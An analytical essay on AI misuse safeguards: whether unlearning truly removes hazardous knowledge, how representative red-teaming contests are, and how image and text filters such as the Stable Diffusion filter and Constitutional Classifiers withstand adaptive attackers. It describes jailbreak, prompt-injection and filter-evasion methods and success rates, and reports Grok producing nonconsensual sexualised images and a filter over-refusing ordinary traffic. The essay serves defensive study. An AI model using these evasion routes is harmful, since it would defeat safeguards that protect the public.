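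A determined state has the experts, money and time to search for a jailbreak. It can also keep the jailbreak secret and use it sparingly, so the developer may never learn of the flaw and patch it. Safeguards can still affect how much the jailbreak is worth. A chatbot's advice may be of little use to a state with its own weapons scientists but could greatly help a state without them. A developer that claims to have made attacks not worth the effort therefore has to specify which attackers it means, just as the government's ten-minute rating for a filing cabinet applies only to someone willing to break it open.

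## The view that dangerous material can be taken out of the model

Making attacks harder does not stop every attacker, so some researchers want to remove the dangerous material from the model itself. Users can switch off a filter or find prompts that get past a model's refusals, but they cannot extract material the model doesn't contain. If unlearning removed the dangerous material, developers would not need to foresee every jailbreak.

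### The removal claim

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, came with a filter against sexual images, but users could easily disable it because the code was public. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) proposed training the generator itself to stop depicting a chosen subject. They claimed that their method removed the subject "permanently", that users could not get around it even with access to the weights, and that developers could therefore distribute the weights safely. Much of their evidence came from pictures the altered generator produced in response to prompts, which doesn't settle what someone with the weights could recover. *VisualErase* (2026), which proposes a newer erasure method, cites work in which researchers recovered erased concepts without using any text.

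Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) made a similar claim for language models in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. They wrote that "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge" that malicious users need. The Center for AI Safety's summary of the paper is blunter, contrasting safeguards that teach a model to suppress or refuse with unlearning, which removes the knowledge "altogether".

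Li and colleagues claimed less than Gandikota and colleagues because they had hosted models in mind. Their attacker can send requests and perhaps buy fine-tuning, but the owner can unlearn the material again before serving the fine-tuned copy. They also proposed giving approved users, such as virologists, access to the original model, which would leave a complete copy on the owner's servers. They were less sure of the result than the summary suggests. Their method changed only three of the model's layers, and they acknowledged that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

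### Comparing with a model that never learned it

Whether a method obfuscates knowledge or removes it is a question researchers can test, if they have a second model for comparison. The first model learned the material and then went through unlearning. The second is the same in every other way, but its developers never trained it on the material. The researchers train both on the same data until they reach the same score, and compare the effort:

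R = effort to restore the material in the treated model / effort to teach it to the never-trained model

R is the effort needed to teach the material back to the unlearned model, divided by the effort needed to teach it to a model that never had it. Effort can be counted in examples, training steps or money. If R is near one, the unlearned model has no head start and the material is gone. If R is near zero, most of the material was still in the weights, so the unlearning only suppressed it.

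In an invented example, a developer tries two unlearning methods on a model that scores 72% on a multiple-choice test of dangerous chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Score before further training | Examples needed to reach 65% | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the material | 26% | 20,000 | 1 (by definition) |
| Treated with method A | 26% | 400 | 0.02 |
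| Treated with method B | 26% | 18,000 | 0.9 |

All three models score the same on the test, but method A hid the material and method B removed nearly all of it. If examples cost five cents each to collect and train on, an attacker with the weights would pay $20 to undo method A and $900 to undo method B.

The model never trained on the material would cost only $1,000 to teach, so even perfect removal could not raise the cost of breaking the model above that. R measures how much of the material is gone, but the cost to break also depends on how hard the subject is to learn. A high R gives very little protection if the missing material would fit in a short manual that anyone can download.

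Recovery is easy to misread without the second model. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes image classifiers retrained from scratch without one class of picture. They scored zero on the missing class before any attack, an average of about 66% after one relearning attack, and about 12% after a different attack. These classifiers had never been trained on that class, so their recovery could not be evidence that unlearning had left knowledge of it behind.

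The same numbers show that R depends on the attack. Real attackers would use the one that took the least effort of those they could find, so a fair test has to try several and keep the lowest effort for each model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this, repeating its relearning at several speeds and reporting the one that recovered the most. However, it compares scores after equal amounts of training rather than the effort needed to reach the same score.

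The main difficulty is getting a model that was never trained on the dangerous material. Building one means repeating the original training without that material, which is often too expensive for a large model. Lee and colleagues used models with 100 million weights, which are tiny by current standards.

### Why a low test score is not enough

A test only measures outputs, and models with very different weights can give the same outputs. To demonstrate this, Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. Any test of outputs would then indicate that the bilingual model had lost its Korean.

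They then trained both models on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, so its earlier knowledge must have left something useful in the weights. As a check, they trained a randomly initialized model to copy the same English-only outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They got the same pattern with arithmetic, using multiplication and division as the forgotten material.

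This result suggests that a better test of outputs would not solve the problem. The bilingual model's outputs matched those of a model with no Korean ability, which is the best result an unlearning method could achieve on such a test, but it was still only suppressing the language.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the reason inside the model by measuring how much each neuron, meaning one of the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, raised or lowered the probability of a fact the model was supposed to forget. Real removal should weaken the neurons that raise that probability. The common unlearning methods they studied mostly strengthened neurons that lower it instead, so the original knowledge was suppressed but remained in the model.

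Further training can disturb the inhibitor. Yang and colleagues used six existing methods to make a version of Meta's Llama forget facts about celebrities, and each reduced its accuracy on those facts to 0%. They then retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose to between 18% and 68%, depending on the method. Lucky guesses might explain the lower figures, but 68% is hard to explain that way, since learning one celebrity's nationality does not reveal another's.

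### Removing data does not control outputs

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that even a method that reached a ratio of one would not control what the model produces. They object that people use "unlearning" for two different goals, removing the influence of certain training data and stopping certain outputs. Achieving either one does not guarantee the other.

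Their best example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. This excluded unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the training data included people's own photographs from Disney World, and the generator can still produce a recognisable Mickey. Similarly, a language model might produce a particular phone number that was not in its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

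A developer could delete more, but it is hard to know where to stop. Deleting the official images of Spider-Man would miss the children in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about comics, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form might prevent pictures of him, but the generator would be useless for much else. A concept like Spider-Man is spread over many pictures that have other uses, so there is no single record to delete as there is in a database.

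Researchers often call retraining without the data the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues keep the phrase in quotation marks because a model retrained this way may still contain too much dangerous knowledge. This also limits what R can establish, since a ratio of one means only that the treated model contains as little of that knowledge as a model that never saw the chosen data.

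### Putting the material back in a request

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) raises a second objection, which applies even when removal is perfect. Language models can learn from the request. If a user explains an unfamiliar game, for example, the model can often play it without any change to its weights. A user can therefore reintroduce what the developer removed by explaining it in the request, which the paper calls "ununlearning".

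In their example, a model knows what ears, eyes and tails are, and what "big", "striped" and "gallops" mean. It uses these to define a cat, a tiger (a big striped cat) and a zebra (a big striped animal that gallops). The developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly. A user can still describe a big striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" and "striped", and then the model could no longer reason about zebras.

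In symbols, if M is the original model, M′ the model after unlearning, and x a forbidden question, then

M(x) ≈ M′(explanation + x)

This needs no training or access to the weights, so a high R does not protect against it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers would still need filters to catch attempts to bring the material back, although they doubt that filters can catch them all. They support their argument with examples rather than experiments, and they assume a model that learns well from requests. They also acknowledge that some tasks need more than a description. But the objection gets stronger as models get better at learning from what users show them.

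### Harmful abilities made of harmless parts

Dangerous material isn't always something a developer can find and remove separately. Bogen and colleagues accept that some of it is, citing sexual images of people who did not consent and the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But they point out that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from an ordinary school chemistry course. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove school chemistry as well.

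Li and colleagues' test covers biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, but they attempted unlearning only for the first two. They were less certain that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

Better reasoning makes this harder too. A weak model may need to have read a dangerous procedure to repeat it, while a stronger one might work it out from textbooks. Removing the procedure could stop the weaker model from supplying it but do very little to stop the stronger one. The model never trained on the procedure would have the same ability, so R would not reveal the problem.

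Even a complete list of forbidden facts would not account for what the user already knows. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who has most of what they need to make a toxic substance but lacks one detail about a reaction. That detail is harmless on its own and useful to honest chemists, so no developer would think of removing it.

### What the attacker has to bring

The reply to these objections is that someone who can already describe a dangerous procedure well enough to teach it to a chatbot doesn't much need the chatbot. A chatbot could help novices most, and they don't know what to teach it. Removal could therefore reduce harm even if some experts got around it.

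Bogen and colleagues note that companies' safety frameworks also often judge chemical and biological dangers by the model and the user together. Under the framework they cite, OpenAI assessed whether a model would enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or would give anyone with basic training enough help to create a threat. Removing a known procedure from the model could greatly reduce its help to people with basic training but hardly affect its help to experts developing something new.

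The strength of the reply depends on how much the attacker has to supply. The attacker can describe the tiger in three words, and the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about cats. For a long laboratory procedure with hundreds of details, the attacker would have to provide nearly the whole procedure, because the model cannot infer most of the details.

But people can supply material they do not understand. A novice who finds a technical paper can paste it into a request and ask for an explanation. Bogen and colleagues describe nearly the same case, in which a user has a recipe but only the model can explain its finer points. A chatbot that searches the web might even find the paper for the attacker, who would then need to know only that it exists.

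Removing dangerous material from a hosted model would still help its owner, because the material would then have to come in through the request or the search results, where a filter can check it. Without removal, a short, innocent-looking question might be enough to get it. The owner of an open-weight model does not get this benefit, because users can paste the material in without a filter checking it.

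## Whether red-teaming finds what attackers will find

Most evidence about how well these defences work comes from people attacking them. A claim that a filter works, or that a model has lost its knowledge of viruses, is only as good as the attempts to disprove it. Real attackers choose their own targets and have no deadline, so a red team can try only a small sample of what they will try. How much the sample shows about real attacks depends on how the testers chose it.

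### What an exercise samples

Suppose a company hires 20 English-speaking security engineers to attack a chatbot through its public website, and they find nothing in two weeks. This shows only what those 20 people could do to that version of the chatbot, with ordinary accounts, in about 1,600 hours of work. A chemist or a Portuguese speaker might still find a fault within an hour, as might a customer who pays to fine-tune the model, or one of the same engineers in a third week.

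The AI Security Institute has often found it much easier to jailbreak models for other purposes than for biological misuse, partly because some monitoring models cover only one kind of request. Coverage also varied within a subject, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. A red team could easily test 20 biology questions, find them all well guarded, and miss another that the system would have answered without an attack.

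The Institute also warns that a capable model may understand a language that a weaker monitoring model does not, so testing only in English can make a system look safer than it is.

### DEF CON and the experts

The White House co-hosted the public contest of August 2023 at DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference. CSET describes challenges ranging from making a model confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem to making it reveal a fake credit card number. Participants attacked the models by typing prompts. CSET objected that this leaves out much of what hackers do, such as stealing a model, tampering with its training data, or reaching private data through a connected plugin. Someone who steals a model can run it without the owner's filters, and testing with prompts would not show how easy the theft is.

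The organisers were stricter the next year. CSET (2024) reports that participants attacked a single model and had to show that it departed significantly from its model card, which describes how the model and its guardrails should behave. Because a model's output is partly random, participants had to prove that their prompt was statistically likely to produce bad answers, not just that it had produced one. A team of judges reviewed the reports by hand all weekend.

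The randomness can also hide faults. If a prompt gets a forbidden answer one time in ten, a tester who tries it once has a 90% chance of missing the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester must try the prompt 29 times, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05. Software can do the repetition, and the 2024 participants used a free tool from the UK institute. But as CSET points out, people still have to decide which faults to look for. Judging by the model card is a convenient way to decide, but it ignores any harm the card's writers did not think of.

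Expert testing usually involves fewer people and more time. The AI Security Institute's testers pose as attackers, with the company's cooperation, and look for a universal jailbreak. One took an expert more than seven hours, and a conference crowd would probably have missed it because contestants in 2023 had less than an hour per task. But members of a small team may share habits, and a few thousand strangers may try something no expert would consider.

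Neither kind of exercise replaces a conventional test attack on the company's computers. CSET found that by 2024 most people at the conference used "AI red-teaming" to mean prompting a language model, and treated attacks on the model's surrounding software as a separate job. A company can therefore truthfully report that it red-teamed a model even if nobody has tried to break into the servers that hold the weights.

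### The agent challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger crowd exercise, which ran for a month that year and offered $171,800 in prizes. The paper is by the UK institute and Gray Swan AI, which runs an online arena for such contests. The targets were agents, language models that can use tools to do things for a user, such as looking up a record or buying a product.

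The organisers built 44 scenarios around 22 models from eight companies, including some unreleased models. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the participant had to make it disclose someone else's. In others, participants tried to make an agent take a forbidden action, adopt a harmful goal or produce forbidden content. The tools were simulated, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. New scenarios appeared every week. Automated judges gave a quick first verdict, which experts from the UK and US government institutes could review on appeal.

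Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to elicit forbidden behaviours from the models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Participants succeeded repeatedly against every model and elicited every forbidden behaviour.

The paper's own success rates are higher because it counts successes per user session, not per attempt. The overall rate was 12.7%. Direct attacks, which participants typed to the agent, worked 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks, which they hid in material the agent would read. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. Testing only what users type would have missed the more serious weakness.

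Afterwards the organisers picked 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks broke between 20% and 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they broke nearly all the scenarios on most models. A beginner working alone would have less success, because these attacks came from a month's work by 2,000 people, but attackers do share what they find.

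Many attacks also worked on models other than the one they were made for. Those that beat the most robust models tended to beat weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to have the same weaknesses. One reusable attack, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on one Google model and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta. A red team can therefore learn about its own product from attacks that worked on a competitor's. A product may also face attacks that its own testers never thought of but someone else found on another model.

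More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The AI Security Institute used the contest's data to compare each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. With only about 20 models, a link that weak could easily be chance. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives the example of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which had similar abilities but differed substantially in how often attacks succeeded. The Institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Developers therefore have to test each new model, even a more capable one, against the attacks that broke the last.

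The prizes affected which attacks were collected, because rewarding the number of breaks, speed and being first gave participants a reason to repeat whatever worked. The success rates describe a competition with those rewards, on models that have since been replaced.

A follow-up contest used newer models, including members of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. But participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Of those submissions, 12.8% succeeded. A company could correctly quote either figure. The 3.2% rate is similar to the earlier contest's 3.4%, but this doesn't show that nothing had improved, because the later contest used different scenarios,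 concentrated on indirect attacks and removed duplicates before counting.

### Twelve defences, tested again

Researchers also publish standalone defences, with test results that appear to show how well they work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of them, most of which had originally been published with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

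In a study by Nasr and colleagues, one defence that had let through 2% of a standard set of attacks let through 96% of the attacks adapted to it. Three of the four filters tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Another defence failed in 76% of cases against an attacker who did not know how it worked, and in 95% against one who did. Red-teamers who know nothing about a defence may therefore overestimate its strength. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers exactly what defence they are testing.

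The original results may have been correct. The designers had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attacks with little computing power, and the defences did stop those. Designers of image classifiers had made the same mistake years earlier. A list of old attacks is a poor sample of what a determined attacker will do next, and a poorer one if designers also use such attacks to build the defence.

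People still found failures that an automated attack missed. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and compared the results with those of an automated attack on some of the same scenarios and defences. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison slightly favours the participants, since a case counted as broken if any one of them broke it, but it suggests that a company relying only on automated red-teaming would have missed nearly a third of the failures.

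These results are strong evidence against the published near-zero rates but much weaker evidence about how much effort a break takes. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves plenty of computing power, and in some tests their software had access to a filter's confidence scores, which the owner of a hosted model can keep private. They also state that they were not trying to measure how hard each defence was to break, which is the measurement most useful to someone who thinks security means making attacks expensive.

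### Crowds and image generators

Red-teaming a picture generator raises some different problems, because people often disagree about whether a picture is harmful. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find prompts that look harmless but produce harmful pictures. In the first round, from July to October 2023, participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. They could submit a picture they considered harmful, and five professional raters then judged it.

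The round attracted 214 people, 88 of whom made submissions. Judging by traffic to the website, more than half the participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa or Oceania. One participant tried over 7,000 prompts and supplied more than a third of the 1,518 submissions, so Quaye and colleagues had to reduce that person's share before analysing the results. Recognising several of the faults required knowing a particular culture's customs or history, so an exercise with almost no African participants would have had trouble finding the faults that Africans would notice first.

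More than half the submissions were sexual pictures, and only about 2% involved hate symbols or harassment. That difference may reflect what the generators do, but it may also reflect what the participants looked for. Participants labelled 407 submissions as stereotypes or bias, but a majority of the five raters agreed on only three submissions in that category. Quaye and colleagues suspect that personal background strongly affects what people recognise as a stereotype, and acknowledge that the raters were probably less varied than the participants. A company that counted only the faults most raters confirmed would have concluded that its generators hardly ever produced stereotypes.

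In the contest, human raters judged 731 of the submitted prompts unsafe, but Google's text classifiers passed 504 of them, or 69%, as safe. Most of those 504 prompts led to unsafe pictures. Classifiers that checked the pictures missed only about 14% of those that people judged unsafe. These rates do not carry over to ordinary use or to current products, because the classifiers date from 2023 and the participants were looking for prompts that seem innocent. But they help explain why owners check the finished picture as well as the request. After four rounds the collection had grown to 6,105 prompts, 3,748 of them unique, according to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), and sexual content still outnumbered hate by about eight to one.

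### Where testers may not look

No public contest can invite people to test whether a generator will produce child sexual abuse imagery. Such a test reveals a fault only by producing an illegal image, since making this imagery is a crime in the UK, including with AI. Offenders who ignore the law can therefore search for faults that honest testers can't. According to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks abuse imagery, assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025.

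In November 2025, the UK government planned to let technology companies and child safety charities become "authorised testers", who could check a model for child sexual abuse imagery before its release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the government telling the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" if they tested for such material. The proposed legal defence for testing also covered extreme pornography and intimate pictures of people who had not consented.

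The change is now in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. But the Act authorises nobody to test until the Secretary of State permits particular organisations to do so, through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. There was no public sign of such regulations by early October 2026. The separate new offences of making or possessing a generator designed for abuse imagery were also not yet in force in late August, according to the Act's official text. Testers in the UK therefore probably still face the old legal risk, and if a developer reports nothing about this harm, it may only be because nobody was allowed to test for it.

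### What "no attack found" proves

Sometimes testers look hard and find nothing. There is an exact answer to what that proves, but only in a simple case. Suppose they pick 1,000 attacks at random from a fixed collection, try each one, and none works. If a share p of the collection works, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

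(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003

The testers can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the collection works. (Dividing three by the number of trials gives this estimate.) But an attacker needs only one working variant, and if the collection contains 100 million, as many as 300,000 could work.

The same arithmetic shows how many tests it would take to rule out a patient attacker. Suppose the owner wants 95% confidence that someone who makes 100 random attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding. The share of attempts that work then has to be below about 0.05%, and confirming that takes about 5,800 tests with no successes. The testers need roughly 58 such tests for every attempt the attacker can make, so against software that makes a million attempts, they would need about 58 million.

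Even the 0.3% limit holds only if the trials are independent, which they often aren't. If the 1,000 attacks are ten ideas with 100 small variations each, and the variations of an idea all work or all fail, then the testers have tried only ten things. The limit rises to 26% of the ideas. The Nibbler enthusiast's 7,000 prompts have a milder version of this problem, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other.

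The calculation also doesn't cover attacks outside the collection. The defences that Nasr and colleagues studied had done well against old attacks but failed against ones that the original tests did not include. A million more trials with the old kind of attack would only have made the designers more confident. No formula can correct for the missing attacks, because nobody can list every attack that people might invent.

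Skilled testers start with whatever seems most likely to work and learn from each failure, so a clean result from them can be worth more than the formula suggests. How much more is a matter of judgement. One way to get a number is to count testers instead of prompts. If ten experts each spend 40 hours on a system and all fail, then with 95% confidence at most 26% of similar experts would succeed in 40 hours. This modest claim depends on the ten being typical and working separately, but it concerns the effort an attack takes, which an owner who hopes to deter attackers needs to know. It does not establish that no bypass exists. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the most a test can do is fail to prove that a defence is broken.

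### Faults that get fixed

A working attack needs much less interpretation. It proves that a fault exists, and the owner of a hosted model can fix it.

Fixing known faults seems to help. The AI Security Institute attributes the stronger biological safeguards it has seen partly to companies working harder to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly, along with better training and more monitoring. The Institute broke one system in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public, but needed a new attack and over seven hours to break another. Because the systems were different, this comparison doesn't measure the effect of any one repair. It does illustrate that red-teaming is most likely to find what attackers will find when the attacks are already public. Anyone can use a published jailbreak, so if a red team tries all the known ones and the company blocks them, people with little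 skill lose the attacks they would have used.

With rarer attacks, two experts may find different faults, and repairing one does not fix the other. An owner may also block the reported attack without correcting the weakness behind it, so a slightly different version will still work. Nasr and colleagues found that models trained on existing attacks remained easy to break with new ones. A retest should therefore include people who have not seen the original report and can try other attacks.

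How organisers handle their results affects how long those results stay useful. Quaye and colleagues released their prompts, so any developer can check a filter against them, but can also tune the filter until it passes. The organisers of the agent challenge planned to publish test cases but keep a private leaderboard, which they would update through later contests, so that developers could not easily get a good score by tuning a model to known attacks. Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks, can keep supplying new attacks while a product is in use. Outsiders often find it hard to check whether the owner then repairs the faults, as Feffer and colleagues complained, unless the owner lets the same testers try again.

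## Whether filters hold against attackers who adapt

Enough is public about two filters to judge how well they withstand attackers who adapt. One was released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. The other is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with the Claude language models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Seventeen forbidden concepts

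The Stable Diffusion filter relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and captions into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so the embedding of the word "nudity" should be close to those of nude pictures. The filter had no documentation, so in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out what it did from the public code.

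Once the generator had made a picture, the software computed the picture's embedding v and compared it with 17 stored embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇, one for each forbidden concept:

similarity = (v · cᵢ) / (|v| × |cᵢ|)

This number, the cosine similarity, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Each of the 17 concepts had its own threshold, and if the picture's similarity to any concept exceeded its threshold, the user got a black image instead. The software also held three "special care" embeddings. If a picture was close to one of them, the filter lowered all 17 thresholds, making a block more likely.

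The developers had published the embeddings but not the words they encoded, because they wanted to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three special-care concepts were depictions of children. The filter did not cover violence or gore. It let through violent pictures of children, because matching a special-care concept only lowered the thresholds for sexual concepts. It also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people.

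The filter was unreliable even at detecting explicit pictures, missing some and blocking harmless ones. Rando and colleagues found that explicit pictures produced by one simple prompt got through about half the time. An embedding summarises a whole picture, so a forbidden part may hardly affect it, and they suggested checking the parts separately. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. When they replaced his name in the prompt with Joe Biden's, Penelope Cruz's or just "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts.

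Anyone running the model could switch the filter off, because it ran as a separate step after generation. A better list of concepts would not have prevented this, so Rando and colleagues thought removing sexual material from the training data would probably do more than any output filter.

### Filters that the user cannot delete

Filters on newer open generators have had mixed results. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tests five of these generators and compares prompts whose harm depends on a particular culture with a control set. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt filter and the image filter each missed 98.9% of the culture-specific prompts, and 97.8% got past both, so adding a second filter blocked only 1.1 percentage points more. Of the control prompts, 90.0% got past both filters.

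Users can't delete the filters around a hosted generator. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) lists five around OpenAI's DALL·E 3: refusals by ChatGPT, a list of banned words, automatic rewriting of the prompt, a classifier for prompts and another for pictures. These layers stop most attacks, but not all. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that a security company, White Circle, ran automated attacks on several hosted generators to get them to produce nude pictures. The attacks on DALL·E 3 succeeded 13.3% of the time.

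Some newer models failed more often than older ones from the same company. Google's Nano Banana 2 failed in 9.5% of attacks and its successor, Nano Banana 2.1, in 20.7%. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 failed in 3.3% and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare in 7.8%. White Circle did not establish why, but EURweb mentions changes in the generators or the filters as possible reasons. Either would mean that a good result for one version can't be assumed to hold for the next.

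An attack counted as a success if at least one of three pictures broke the rules. If the three were independent, a success rate of 7.8% would mean that each picture had about a 2.7% chance of breaking the rules (1 − 0.973³ ≈ 0.08). Someone who wants only one such picture and can keep asking would still get it fairly soon, unless the generator's owner bans the account first.

New safeguards don't always stop attackers who adapt. In June 2026 the security firm Mindgard told the BBC that a modified prompt made ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent pictures, and OpenAI added safeguards in response. Mindgard's researchers then found other ways round them, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), which relays the BBC's report.

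Some image tools failed even without any adaptation by attackers. In January 2026, Reuters journalists uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues, all clothed, to xAI's chatbot Grok and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. According to Dagens' *Despite controversies and restrictions, Grok still generates nonconsensual sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, and with 29 of 43 five days later, after X had announced new restrictions. Reuters could not determine whether the restrictions caused the drop, which could easily be chance with so few requests. The restrictions had also focused on public posts, while the journalists made their requests in private. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta declined similar requests.

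### From written rules to a filter

Filters for text have to recognise dangerous help in any language or style, which is harder than matching 17 concepts. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of rules that they call a constitution. Half of it describes forbidden content, such as help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The other half describes permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry and lists of common medicines, to stop the filter from blocking everything that looks like chemistry.

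A language model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers for every rule. Software translates the examples, rewords them and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. The researchers add harmless conversations collected from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate a new training set without waiting for examples from real attackers.

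They used this material to train two classifiers, each itself a language model. The input classifier evaluates the whole request. The output classifier has to work on unfinished answers, because users see them appear word by word. After each token, it estimates the probability pₜ that the whole answer will turn out harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the answer stops there.

During training, each example answer has a label y, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training reduces this quantity:

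loss = λ × L + Σₜ error(y, pₜ)

The sum adds up the estimate's error at every token. L is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. During training, the researchers gradually replaced pₜ with the highest estimate so far, because in real use one high estimate ends the answer and nothing later can undo that.

### Two public tests

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten questions about dangerous weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent 3,200 to 7,400 hours on the attacks, and they received 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

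A grader scored each answer by how many expected technical points it contained. Nine reports passed the half-detail mark on more than six questions, but none matched the full detail of an unprotected model on more than five. Many of the high scorers had exploited weaknesses in the grading, for example by getting very long answers that picked up points through sheer volume. One report seemed to succeed completely, because a programming error let up to 128 extra tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier had worked, but the error would still have helped an attacker.

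The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it refused about 19 more than before, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and it required 23.7% more computation. Automated jailbreak attempts against it succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% when Claude had only its refusal training.

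A prototype of the filter withstood thousands of hours of attack by people, and a later version hardly ever refused legitimate requests, but the results don't show that either version did both. The automated attacks on the later version included some kinds left out of its training, which made them a better test than a replay of old attacks. However, they did not adjust to each failure as a person would.

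In February 2025, anyone could try to make a Claude model protected by filters answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

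Anthropic argues that the conditions favoured the attackers. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real novice would have to find out in a laboratory. The company also left the filter unchanged all week, though it could have updated the filter after the first success. Both points are fair, but the participants had a week and a modest prize, and somebody planning an attack on a city may have more time and a stronger motive.

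Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to Anthropic's definition of success because he thought a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because they reasoned that a novice needs reliable, detailed answers at nearly every step of a long procedure. In a rough model, they gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. With ten steps, the chance of getting every answer in full would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

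That reasoning applies much better to a novice who needs ten answers and has one method than to an expert who needs one missing answer. The number of successful reports ranged from four for the hardest question to over 30 for the easiest. An attacker can also combine several partial jailbreaks. Even a narrow jailbreak can have large consequences. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic described the jailbreak behind a US government directive against its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models as potentially "narrow, non-universal".

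### Screening the whole exchange

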